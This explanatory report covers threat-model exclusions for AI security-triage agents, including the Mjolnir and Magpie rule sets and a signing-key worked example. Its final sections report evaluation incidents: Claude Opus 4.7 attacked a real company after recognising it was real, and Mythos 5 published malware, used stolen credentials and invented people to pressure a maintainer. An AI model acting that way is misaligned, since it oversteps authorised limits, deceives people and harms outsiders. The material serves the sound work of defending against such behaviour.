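The test is weak evidence, though. One person ran it on one project, and didn't run the same scanners without the policy. The developer thought the results contained less noise than comparable runs on projects without a written policy, but scanners may produce fewer bad reports on curl anyway, because its code has had so much scrutiny. The developer has since been building a scanner that relies on such documents. Nobody counted how many real vulnerabilities the scanners demoted by mistake.

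### What happened when researchers took the threat model away

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, ran the comparison that the curl test lacked. Mjolnir is a group of agents that looks for flaws in roots of trust, the chips or parts of chips that check a computer's software as it starts. One agent examines each file, another merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer rejects findings that the code and the threat model don't support. Another agent then tries to demonstrate the remaining findings. Nearly all the agents receive the project's threat model, which is at most 90 lines long.

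The researchers ran Mjolnir on the firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, three times with the threat model and three times without it. They did the same with a simpler agent working alone. Caliptra's maintainers then judged the findings without knowing which set-up had produced them.

| Set-up | Real findings | False findings | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir with the threat model | 24 | 0 | 100% |
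| Mjolnir without it | 16 | 5 | 76.2% |
| Single agent, whole folder, with the threat model | 11 | 3 | 78.6% |
| Single agent, whole folder, without it | 10 | 5 | 66.7% |
| Single agent, one file at a time, with the threat model (sample) | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Single agent, one file at a time, without it (sample) | 9 | 3 | 75% |

Without the threat model, Mjolnir reported some of Caliptra's documented conventions about whom to trust as ways to bypass Caliptra's security checks. The reviewer rejected such findings when it had the threat model. The threat model made no difference to the agent that saw one file at a time, perhaps because that agent couldn't look up the checks in other files anyway.

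The number of real findings also fell, from 24 to 16, so the threat model may have helped the agents find problems as well as dismiss them. Caliptra puts physical attacks in scope and requires defences against them, and an agent that knows this can look for missing defences. The experiment therefore tested a whole threat model, and an exclusion list alone might have less effect.

The numbers are small, and when more than one expert judged the same finding, they agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance. MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputed cases by checking the code. Without those cases, Mjolnir's score with the threat model is still perfect, at 18 out of 18.

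A more serious problem appeared in a separate test on 34 known bugs. The agents that examined the files found 18, and the review stages then wrongly dismissed 8 of those. A stronger model found 19 and wrongly dismissed only 2. The researchers didn't repeat this test without the threat model, so nobody knows whether the document contributed to the mistakes. The company should give its agents the exclusion but keep the findings they dismiss.

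### Giving the reason along with the rule

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* excludes flaws that make a transfer go on for ever. The reason is that transfers already stall for many innocent causes, so any program that uses curl must be able to cope. Suppose an agent finds a flaw that makes curl ignore the time limit a program has set. The label "never-ending transfers" covers it, but the reason doesn't, because the program did take precautions and the flaw defeated them. curl notes that a problem of this kind might be a security issue after all.

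curl treats memory leaks the same way. It dismisses small ones because long-running programs have to deal with growing memory use anyway. A large leak can still count as a security problem, since an attacker might use it to bring a service down. A leak might also count if it contains sensitive data.

A stated reason can also help readers apply a rule to cases its author didn't list. curl excludes attacks that trick a user into running a specially written command, because an attacker who can do that could have the user run something far worse, such as a command that deletes every file. The exclusion doesn't mention configuration files, but the scanner with the 150,000-line file seems to have applied it to one, which was sensible because the same reasoning holds.

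Anthropic's standard instructions for security reviews contain less detailed exclusions. *Security review* excludes every finding about denial of service (attacks that make a service unavailable) or memory use. An agent following those rules would drop the large leak that curl's maintainers want reported. Another rule excludes findings about secrets stored on disk "if they are otherwise secured". An agent might decide that an encrypted backup of the signing key meets that description and drop a finding about it, even though the company deliberately kept that backup in scope. Instructions meant for every project can't reflect each project's reasons. But the company should read its scanners' built-in exclusions before relying on them, because nobody at the company has accepted those risks.

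Having to give a reason can also show that a rule is too broad. One entry in potiuk's draft threat model for JMeter said that opening a test plan, the file that describes a test, can run code, and that this is intended. Two reviewers agreed that this was acceptable only for code that comes with JMeter. If a crafted file could make JMeter run something else, that would be a vulnerability. One of them then looked at the code and found that the restriction on what a file may load first blocked everything and then allowed everything. In a twelve-year-old comment beside it, a developer had asked how much the project should worry about this. The reviewers couldn't simply tighten the restriction, because that would stop other people's plug-ins from loading, but they now knew that the code didn't separate the two cases.

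The same draft marks the source of each statement. About ten came from JMeter's existing documents, and about 26 were inferences that the maintainers had yet to confirm. Software had drafted the text, so without these marks an agent could mistake another program's guess for policy. In the company's files, a guess about what Marsh would probably accept should never count as an exclusion.

All this rests on examples. Neither the curl test nor the Mjolnir experiment compared the same rule with and without a reason.

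### Principles in Node.js, examples in Django

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, lists what it trusts, such as the operating system, and what it doesn't, such as data arriving over the network. If an attack needs control of something trusted, Node.js doesn't count it as a vulnerability. An agent can apply this principle to an attack that nobody has described before. Node.js also warns developers that some of the excluded problems still threaten the applications they build, which is useful to tell an agent working on such an application.

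Django, a framework for building websites in Python, relies more on examples. One is a short program that passes an email address from a visitor to Django's function for sending mail without checking it. Django rejects reports based on such code because checking the input is the developer's job. Scanners produce many reports of this type, and an agent can compare its finding with the sample almost line by line. According to Socket's *Django Joins curl in Pushing Back on AI Slop Security Reports*, Django also has a note addressed to AI tools. It forbids invented vulnerabilities and requires a check that the problem can be reproduced. The note should improve reports, but it doesn't define what is in scope.

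Node.js's method copes better with new attacks, though an agent given only a principle may apply it too widely. Django's leaves less room for argument about common attacks, but code that merely looks similar may mislead an agent that has only examples. The company has just one boundary to define, so it can state the principle and give an example on each side.

### Structured formats

The company might prefer a format with fixed fields, so that ordinary software could find every exclusion and detect when one expires. Several formats nearly do this. OpenSSF Security Insights is a file of facts about an open-source project's security. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) records whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. NIST's OSCAL is a format for exchanging security plans and assessments. Threagile is an open-source tool that generates a list of risks from a description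 of a system and tracks what people decide about each one. Scanner ignore files list the findings that a scanner should stop showing.

| Format | Adversary | Reason | Owner | Expiry | Do agents read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Insights | Only in free text | Only in free text | No field for each exclusion | No field for each exclusion | It has lists of what is in and out of scope, but scanners don't appear to use them |
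| VEX | Barely; one standard reason is that an attacker can't control the vulnerable code | Yes | Names who made the statement, who may not own the risk | No | Researchers have tested agents on producing these judgements |
| OSCAL | Yes, by reference to a threat or in free text | Yes | Yes, through responsible roles | A deadline for resolving the risk | Not established |
| Threagile risk tracking | No separate field | Yes | Names who checked the decision | Records the decision date only | Not established |
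| Scanner ignore files | No | In many tools | Rarely | In some tools | Ordinary scanners do, and AWS's agent reads its own version |

An agent can open any of these files it finds, so the last column shows whether agents are known to use them. For VEX, the evidence is about agents writing the files. *VEX-Bench* (2026) gives agents a project's code and the identifier of a known vulnerability in a component the project uses. The agents have to decide whether the project is affected, choose a standard label such as "code not reachable", and explain their reasoning. AWS's filtering.md accepts reasons as free text, but AWS describes no field for an owner or an expiry date. One of its sample hints records only that the security team has approved something, without naming anyone a later reader could ask.

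VEX would be a particularly bad place to record the company's exclusion. The closest status, "not affected", means that the vulnerability doesn't endanger the product, but the excluded attack does endanger the signing server, and the company has accepted that risk.

OSCAL could hold most of the entry, but it is designed for formal assessments and has more structure than a small company needs to record one paragraph. For now, plain text in the repository is the better choice. If the expiry date is in a fixed format, a simple script can warn people before that date without using an AI model to interpret the entry.

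### The company's text for its agents

Agents have no use for some of the signed entry's twelve parts, so a shorter version goes in the threat-model file. The left-hand column below contains its complete text. SECURITY.md links to the threat-model file, and AGENTS.md includes an instruction for agents to read both files before they report a finding or change the signing system.

| What the agent reads | Why the line is there |
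|---|---|
| Accepted risk 7: theft of the signing key from the signing server. | The number lets an agent cite the entry and lets a person find the signed original. Naming the server keeps an agent from applying the entry to a laptop. |
| Out of scope: attacks that involve opening or replacing this server or attaching equipment to it, and that score 25 points or more on the Common Criteria scale. This includes attacks through another person and tampering before delivery. | Both conditions have to hold. As in the signed entry, a limit on effort replaces "state agency". |
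| Reason: protection against such attacks costs more than we can pay this year. The attacks are possible and would harm our customers. | Without this, an agent might tell someone that the weakness is harmless. The reason also shows when the exclusion may no longer be justified. If an agent finds a cheap fix, people will want to hear about it. |
| Still in scope: all remote attacks, all physical attacks that score below 25 points, backups of the key, and developers' laptops. | An agent might otherwise shorten the entry to "physical attacks don't matter", as people did with the one-line version. |
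| Example in scope: starting the server from a USB stick (8 points). Example out of scope: five months' work by specialists in several fields, using custom-built equipment (31 points). | Agents may score attacks badly, and the examples give them something to compare. The second assumes public information and less than a day with the server: 15 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 7. |
| Do not remove or weaken the cabinet lock, the access list or the disk encryption because of this entry. | A coding agent can't unlock the cabinet, but it could switch off encryption in a set-up script because that seemed unnecessary. |
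| Accepted by Helen Marsh, chief technology officer, on 2026-12-01. Ends 2027-11-30. After that date, treat these attacks as in scope. | The agent knows whom to name when it refers a question to a person. A model may not know today's date, so whoever runs the agent has to supply it. |
| Report any published method or kit that would bring such an attack below 25 points. | An agent may come across this reopening condition in its work. People have to watch for the others, such as a change of data centre. |
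| If you can't tell whether this entry applies, report the finding and explain what you couldn't establish. | The agent has something to do other than guess. (Projects such as Apache Magpie also set an order in which to apply their rules, a subject that comes later.) |

The text leaves out the estimated losses, the chance of a theft and the specialist firm's role. These details would help Marsh decide whether to renew the entry, but an agent doesn't need them to sort a finding and might repeat them in a public comment. For the same reason, the company should write the whole text as if a customer will read it.

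After adding the files, the company should check that its agents load them. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list the instruction files it is using. That confirms only that AGENTS.md has loaded, so the company should also test each agent with two invented findings. The agent should keep the one about the USB stick in scope and cite accepted risk 7 for the one about the five-month attack.

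## Rules for an agent that checks a finding against the exclusions

An agent that has read accepted risk 7 still has to decide whether a particular finding falls under it. If it decides differently from one week to the next, nobody can tell what the company is defending. Apache Magpie is a collection of instructions and tools that lets open-source maintainers use agents to sort security reports and review code. Its threat model, which Magpie's maintainers reviewed in November 2026, includes a written procedure for deciding whether a finding falls under an accepted risk.

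The threat model follows a rubric from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that gives grants for open-source security. The rubric divides a threat model into 19 numbered sections, so an agent can look for a topic such as trusted inputs under the same number in every project that uses it. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 75 project committees used an Alpha-Omega tool to help prepare threat models for a round of scans in August 2026. The foundation's security staff checked each threat model against the code before any scanner used it.

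### What the agent has to establish

In Magpie's procedure, the agent first identifies the affected component and checks whether the project supports it. It lists the inputs that the attacker controls and looks up how far the project trusts each one. It works out what kind of attacker the report assumes and whether the threat model includes that attacker. Then it checks whether the finding breaks any of the project's promises, which Magpie calls claimed properties, and looks for a disclaimer, a statement that the project doesn't provide some protection.

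In the maintainers' example, someone reports that Magpie's tool for connecting to GitLab follows a redirect to another website and sends the user's access token there, so an attacker on the network could steal the token. Magpie supports the tool, and its threat model includes attackers who control a reply that arrives over the network, as this one does. The maintainers promise that the tool won't forward credentials to another site, and no disclaimer covers the case. The report is therefore valid, and its severity is critical.

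The agent can check a finding against the exclusions only because people wrote the lists in advance. Magpie sorts inputs into twelve classes. Comments on a private issue tracker are untrusted, since an outsider may have written them, while a project's shared settings are trusted because they change only after review. Each of the 36 promises has a severity and a symptom from a short fixed list, such as leaked information or an action nobody approved, and many have conditions. An agent that thinks a finding looks dangerous has to name the promise that the finding breaks.

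Magpie also has 17 disclaimers, many of which warn about a "false friend", a feature that looks like a protection but isn't one. For example, one tool checks certain commands before an agent runs them. It doesn't confine the agent, so a report that the agent can still read a private file in some other way doesn't show that the tool has failed.

### The order of the rules

With the facts established, the agent goes down a list of rules and stops at the first that fits.

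| Order | Rule | Magpie's disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The finding exactly matches one that the project has already ruled out | KNOWN-NON-FINDING |
| 2 | The component is unsupported | OUT-OF-MODEL: unsupported-component |
| 3 | The attack needs an unsupported configuration | OUT-OF-MODEL: non-default-build |
| 4 | The fault lies in other people's software, which Magpie used as documented | OUT-OF-MODEL: dependency-contract |
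| 5 | The attacker must control a trusted input | OUT-OF-MODEL: trusted-input |
| 6 | The attacker needs an ability that the threat model excludes | OUT-OF-MODEL: adversary-not-in-scope |
| 7 | A disclaimer covers the finding | BY-DESIGN: property-disclaimed |
| 8 | The finding breaks a promise | VALID, or VALID-HARDENING for a misuse that is easy to prevent |
| 9 | None of the above | MODEL-GAP, which goes to a person |

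The order of the rules matters because more than one may fit a finding. For example, if a flaw breaks a promise but affects only an experimental feature, rule 2 closes the report before the agent reaches rule 8. All seven rules that can close a report come before the one that can confirm it. This saves work on hopeless reports, but a carelessly worded exclusion will always override a promise. If a finding reaches rule 9, the maintainers must revise the threat model as well as decide the case.

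The draft threat model for Apache Groovy, a programming language, is written for scanning software. It uses most of the same dispositions but treats unfamiliar attackers differently. Groovy's maintainers list what an attacker can do, and a finding that needs any other ability is out of scope. Magpie's maintainers instead list the abilities they exclude, so a report isn't closed for relying on an ability that nobody thought of. Groovy's approach suits a language because a language is meant to run the code it receives, and scanners would otherwise keep reporting this as a flaw. Magpie's approach suits the signing key better because the company can't have accepted an attack that nobody there had thought of.

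Groovy's maintainers treat "out of scope" as a starting point that a triager can change if the behaviour would surprise a developer who had followed Groovy's security advice. They also tell scanners to pass ambiguous findings to a person and never drop them silently.

Magpie excludes physical access to the workstation of the operator, the maintainer who runs the agent. Its stated reason is that an agent has no authority over who touches the computer, so maintainers have to protect their own machines. That is fair for software that runs on someone else's laptop, and Chromium makes much the same argument. But the exclusion doesn't define physical access or set any limit on the attacker's effort, so it covers both a visitor with a USB stick and a state laboratory.

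The rules also handle physical access awkwardly. The project lists it as out of scope, but rule 6 refers to a separate list of excluded abilities that doesn't mention it. A person would make the connection, but an agent that followed the rules literally might find no match and escalate the report. That would waste a little time but do no harm.

### Which statements may close a report

Magpie's maintainers label each statement in the threat model with its source. Under their chosen policy, which they call strict, only two of the four labels allow an agent to close a report.

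| Label | Where the statement comes from | Can it close a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A file that a maintainer wrote, cited by location | Yes |
| Maintainer, with a date | A member of the project's management committee, who confirmed it on the record | Yes |
| Assumption, with a question number | A cautious default that nobody has approved | No, the report goes to a person |
| Inferred, with a question number | Somebody's reading of the code, or of the absence of a feature | No, the report goes to a person |

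The rule against inferred statements applies even under a looser policy. Suppose an agent sees that the company's signing program has no defence against someone reading the server's memory, and infers that physical attacks must be out of scope. The company may have chosen to leave out the defence, or it may have overlooked it. Many vulnerabilities are missing defences, so an agent that could close reports on this basis would treat the vulnerability itself as evidence that someone had accepted the risk.

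An assumption is usually more careful than that, but as with the engineer's remark, nobody with authority has agreed to it. The strict policy therefore holds agents to the distinction between excluding a threat and accepting a risk. In the company's file, Marsh's dated acceptance would count as a maintainer's statement, and an agent's guess about her views would count as an inferred statement.

The question numbers give people a list to work through. In November 2026 Magpie's maintainers answered eleven open questions and checked each answer against the code. One question concerned an attacker who gets a change into Magpie's main code without a second person's approval. The maintainers kept this attacker in scope because they had suspended the usual review requirement during other work. Apache APISIX's threat model similarly repeats every inferred statement in a list of open questions, and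 by May 2026 its maintainers had no open questions left.

Groovy's draft still contains inferred statements, including one that Groovy's settings reflect the wishes of whoever runs it and not an attacker's. This is probably true, but under Magpie's strict policy an agent couldn't close a report based on that statement alone.

The labels record who vouches for a statement, but the statement can still be wrong. For example, a maintainer can write a disclaimer that covers more than anyone intended.

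### Trying the rules on old reports

To look for such mistakes, Magpie's maintainers ran what they call a backtest before publishing the threat model. They took about 40 items from the project's history, including bug reports, code changes and automated scanner alerts, and classified them blind, using the draft. If the draft called for dismissing a problem that the project had fixed, something in the draft was wrong. Three of the draft's statements failed this test.

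| What the draft put out of scope | Problem that the project had fixed | How the maintainers narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used only to develop Magpie, as unsupported | A testing tool followed links to files outside its sandbox, the area meant to contain it | These tools are in scope, because they run on contributors' computers |
| Rules that forbid an agent certain actions, as merely advisory | Rules against writing to certain files had no effect | Only rules about shell commands are advisory; those on the file tools count as real controls |
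| Limits on which approved operations each caller may use | An agent could edit the policy file that sets those limits | The disclaimer no longer covers the policy file |

Reviewers then found two more statements that were too broad, although neither had closed any of the old items. The first disclaimed a tool that manages containers, which are isolated packages of running software. Magpie doesn't promise that the tool will stop a program from breaking out of its container. But it does promise to keep one project away from another's containers, and the disclaimer also covered the filter that does this. The second statement was rule 4, on faults in other people's software. It could have closed a report about a malicious component that got past Magpie's own defences, which exist partly to contain such components.

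Each of the five started from a reasonable idea but was worded too broadly, much like the company's one-line version, "Physical attacks are out of scope." After the changes, the rules closed none of the problems the project had fixed. The maintainers got the same result when they repeated the exercise on the revised threat model in November. They now require this check for every proposed change. If a change would close a problem they once fixed, they can narrow the change but can't widen another exclusion to get around this.

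In the first run, the draft would have wrongly closed three of about 40 items, even though people who knew the project well had prepared it. The later runs are weaker evidence, because the maintainers had by then edited the document to fit those items and added five promises to cover items the draft had missed. A fair test would need reports that arrived after those edits. Even then, 40 new reports with no wrong closures would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

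The old items also came from problems somebody had noticed, so a statement that wrongly excludes some other kind of attack will pass, as did the two that only the reviewers caught.

The test also cannot show whether the rules send too many reports to people. Nearly all the items were real problems, so a threat model with no exclusions would have passed with a perfect score. If the software company ran its own version, it should mix in reports that deserve to be closed, such as the one about starting the server from a USB stick and several differently worded descriptions of the five-month laboratory attack.

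### Three findings about the signing key

The company's text for its agents lists an exclusion and what remains in scope, but it contains no promise. Under Magpie's rule 8, a finding is valid only if it breaks a promise, so even a disastrous remote flaw would be handled under rule 9. The company therefore needs to add one sentence: "Nobody without authorisation can copy or use the signing key, except through an attack that accepted risk 7 covers."

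Suppose an agent then has to route three findings.

| | Debugging page | Key in memory | Login flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | A web page left over from testing shows the server's memory, including the key, to any remote user | Someone who opens the server and attaches equipment can read the key while the server signs an update | A fault in the remote login program lets an outsider read the key, and a government warns that a state group is using it |
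| What the attacker controls | A web request | Equipment attached to the server | A login request |
| Attacker assumed | Anyone on the internet | Someone with access to the opened server | A state group on the internet |
| Does accepted risk 7 apply? | No, because nobody touches the server | Yes, if the attack scores 25 points or more | No, because nobody touches the server |
| Disposition | VALID | OUT-OF-MODEL: adversary-not-in-scope, if it reaches 25 points | VALID |

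The debugging page is simple. It breaks the promise, and nothing excludes it.

The key in memory takes more work to check, because opening the server meets only one of the exclusion's two conditions. The agent also needs a score for the attack's difficulty. If the attack matches the 31-point example in the company's text, the agent can close the finding and cite accepted risk 7. If published instructions have brought the score below 25 points, the finding is valid. An agent that has read only the signing program's code will know that the key is in memory but not how hard it is to extract, so it should escalate the finding the first time. Researchers have attached $1,000 devices to the memory of other servers, which suggests that the score may be below 25.

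There may also be an easy improvement. If the program signs one update a week but always keeps the key in memory, wiping the key after each use would give an attacker much less opportunity. An agent following Magpie's order would close the finding under rule 6 before it could label it as hardening under rule 8. Groovy's maintainers use VALID-HARDENING more broadly, for behaviour that isn't a vulnerability but they choose to improve anyway, in public and at normal priority. The company could get the same benefit by telling its agents to mention any easy fix when they close a finding.

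The login flaw stays in scope because the exclusion requires both physical access and a high level of effort, and this attack has no physical part. That holds even if the group spent years on the attack and it would score 40 points. An agent is most likely to get this finding wrong because it involves a state, and the exclusion has always been about states. The group's identity should change only the urgency. Someone is already using the flaw, so the agent should record the finding and also alert whoever handles incidents. Criminals may also learn to use it.

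### Wrong closures and needless escalations

How readily the agent should escalate depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *p* be the chance that a finding the agent wants to close is really in scope, *W* the cost of closing it wrongly, and *E* the cost of having a person check it. Closing the finding is cheaper only if *pW* is less than *E*, or in other words if

*p* < *E*/*W*.

Suppose an hour-long check by an engineer costs $100, and a wrongly closed finding has a 1% chance of ending in a stolen key. These figures are invented, like the company's estimated losses. If a stolen key loses the company $4 million, *W* is 1% of that, or $40,000, and the agent should close the finding only if the chance of being wrong is below 0.25%, or one in 400. With customers' losses included, *W* is $20 million and the limit falls to one in 200,000. Nobody can measure an agent's reliability that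 finely. In the Mjolnir test on known bugs, the review stages wrongly dismissed nearly half of the bugs the agents had found. The agent should therefore close a finding only when the text of an exclusion plainly covers it.

The formula is biased toward escalation, though, because it treats every hour of an engineer's time as equally available. Checking 400 escalated findings a month would occupy two or three people full-time. The company doesn't have those people, so someone will start skimming reports and may wrongly close a finding under their own name.

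Open-source projects already have many findings to check. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* (2026) counts 88,601 vulnerabilities published by 29 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025, and notes that mostly unpaid volunteers deal with those in open-source projects. It also reports that Drupal, a system for running websites, had 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Written exclusions help with this workload. The Apache Software Foundation found that scans cost about a fifth less when the scanner had a reviewed threat model, though it didn't report how many real problems those threat models wrongly excluded.

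Closing a report by mistake has become riskier. According to ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), an AI-written report was quite likely to be worthless in 2025, but by mid-2026 it probably described a real bug, even if it often misjudged how severe or exploitable the bug was. An agent that dismisses exaggerated reports may therefore miss real flaws. Valsorda's *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) adds that attackers can run the same AI models as defenders. If the company's agent finds a flaw and closes it by mistake, someone else's agent can probably find it too.

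Wrong closures are also harder to discover. An engineer who opens a needless escalation sees the mistake within the hour, but nobody normally rereads a closed finding. Scanners make this worse because they put dozens of findings into one report, and a triager who sees that most are out of scope may close them all. Groovy's maintainers require a separate disposition for each finding, and the company could adopt the same rule at no cost.

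The company can reduce the time engineers spend on escalated findings without closing more findings on doubtful grounds. Several reports about the key in memory need only one decision, so the agent should group them. Once an engineer has scored the attack, the company can add the score, the reasoning, the engineer's name and the date to the threat-model file. The agent can then apply that decision to later reports of the same attack, and needs to ask again only if a report describes an easier method.

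## When an agent misreads an exclusion or is given a false one

An agent that wrongly closes a report leaves an existing weakness in place, but one that acts on a misreading can create a new weakness. Suppose the software company also runs one agent that maintains the signing server's set-up scripts, another that watches the server's logs, and a third that carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. All three have read accepted risk 7, the company's decision to bear the risk of high-effort physical attacks on that server.

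### What an exclusion doesn't permit

The maintenance agent might remove a protection because it seems pointless once these attacks are excluded. The company's text for agents already forbids removing the cabinet lock, the access list or the disk encryption. Before removing any other protection, the agent should name the weaker attackers that the protection stops. If it says there are none, a person should check that answer.

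Suppose an agent monitoring a server's logs sees that the server restarted at three in the morning, a memory module has a new serial number, and the door records show a visit that nobody at the company booked. If the agent has learned that attaching equipment to the server is out of scope, it may close the alert. That would be a mistake, because the company only decided not to pay for preventing such an attack, and early warning is nearly the only defence it has left.

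Helen Marsh's signed entry tells staff what to do if they see the attack, but the shorter text for agents leaves that part out. It needs one more line:

> If you see signs that someone has opened or replaced this server, or attached equipment to it, pause signing and phone the duty engineer. Do this even if we don't defend against that kind of attack.

The agent can safely pause signing by itself, since a false alarm would only delay an update by a few hours. Withdrawing the key affects every customer, so a person should decide whether to do it.

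The testing agent can do the most harm to other people. It may be asked to get the signing key, find the server well defended, and then notice that the data centre operator's door system has a weak password. The company doesn't own that system and can't authorise an attack on it.

### Two meanings of "out of scope"

In a threat model, "out of scope" means that the design doesn't defend against something, while in the instructions for a penetration test it means that the tester must not touch something. People can usually tell which kind of document they are reading, but an agent may have both in its context at once. It can then misread "The operator's door system is out of scope" as a statement about what the design defends against when it is a prohibition, or the reverse.

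| Where the sentence appears | What the writer meant | How an agent might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | "We don't protect this system ourselves." | The testing agent takes it for an undefended way in. |
| Test instructions | "Don't attack this system." | A reviewing agent closes a report that anyone can print a pass to the building. |

The two kinds of document also need opposite rules for whatever they leave out. Defenders should treat an attack that nobody thought of as in scope, because nobody has accepted the risk, but testers should treat a computer that nobody thought of as off limits, because nobody has given permission to attack it. An agent that applied the defenders' rule during a test would treat everything its instructions left out as a permitted target.

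The company can avoid the confusion by keeping the phrase out of text that agents read.

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "These physical attacks are out of scope." | "We do not defend this server against these attacks. This does not permit anyone to attempt them or to remove a protection." |
| "The operator's door system is out of scope." | "Do not connect to, scan or test the operator's door system. If you notice a weakness in it, report it." |
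| "The signing server is in scope." | "You may test the signing server over the network, at the address below, from 7 to 11 December. Do not touch anything else, including systems that these instructions don't mention." |
| "The test network has no internet access." | "Do not use the internet. If you find a connection, stop and report it." |

The last change may look fussy, but several organisations would have been better off in 2026 if Anthropic had made it sooner.

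### When the environment wasn't what the agents had been told

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It had searched its records of test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them.

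In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, the model did have internet access. The prompt was therefore wrong about what the model could reach, and it did not put outsiders off limits.

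| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. | It concluded that it was still in a simulation. |
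| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | It concluded that the target was real, and stopped. |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if this were the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions.

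Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed more of the problem to the models. It said they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue and were willing to do harm for a narrow goal. The later account is more convincing, because a false statement about the internet helps explain why Mythos 5 was confused but not why Opus 4.7 continued after working out the truth.

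Anthropic paused the tests and changed how it runs them. A separate AI model now monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to cut off the internet by default and to check the connection before every evaluation. In their prompts, testers should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and phrase the limits as instructions instead of descriptions.

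### When the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed its own incident on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

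In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it discovered the activity only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the fourth day. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post by Chaos Labs, the prompts listed which networks were inside and outside the test, but in several runs a configuration error marked the intended entry point as forbidden. AISI confirms that some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. The mistaken exclusion made the task impossible under the stated rules, which probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions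 sometimes behaved the same way.

In a technical report quoted in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI admits that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, such as deceiving people. Schneier judges in the same article that Mythos 5 went well beyond its assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. He also doubts that better prompts can solve the problem in general, because so much depends on context that the models don't grasp.

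AISI had itself accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access, and it admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. Its staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

The software company should make the same check before a penetration test, because an address with one wrong digit could leave its agent with no permitted target. It should also tell the agent to stop and report the problem if that happens.

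### How far an explicit prohibition helps

Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) later tested something close to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, where they replayed the attack on the open-source project in a simulation. During a long task, the software that runs an agent periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited that summary before letting Mythos 5 continue.

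They first added up to 16 true statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section ordering it not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25. This supports Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions.

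But 3 in 25 is far too many for a limit that protects strangers, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, at 95% confidence. An order in the main instructions might work better than one in a summary, though Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test that.

They also asked the models directly about the maintainer. With about four of the added statements in place, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the comparison showed some gap between their answers and their actions. The company therefore has to rehearse the test in a sealed copy of the network and watch what its testing agent does, because asking the agent to explain the rules won't show whether it will follow them.

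A broader experiment gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may understate the problem, because these models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated.

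Some of the bad reasoning came from the idea of scope itself. Mythos 5 inferred that the person it had found must be part of the exercise, because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. It thus used a rule against attacking outsiders as a reason to go ahead. A few answers relied on the person's absence from the list of forbidden targets, though such a list wouldn't name a stranger. Others treated the project's ordinary CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was bait.

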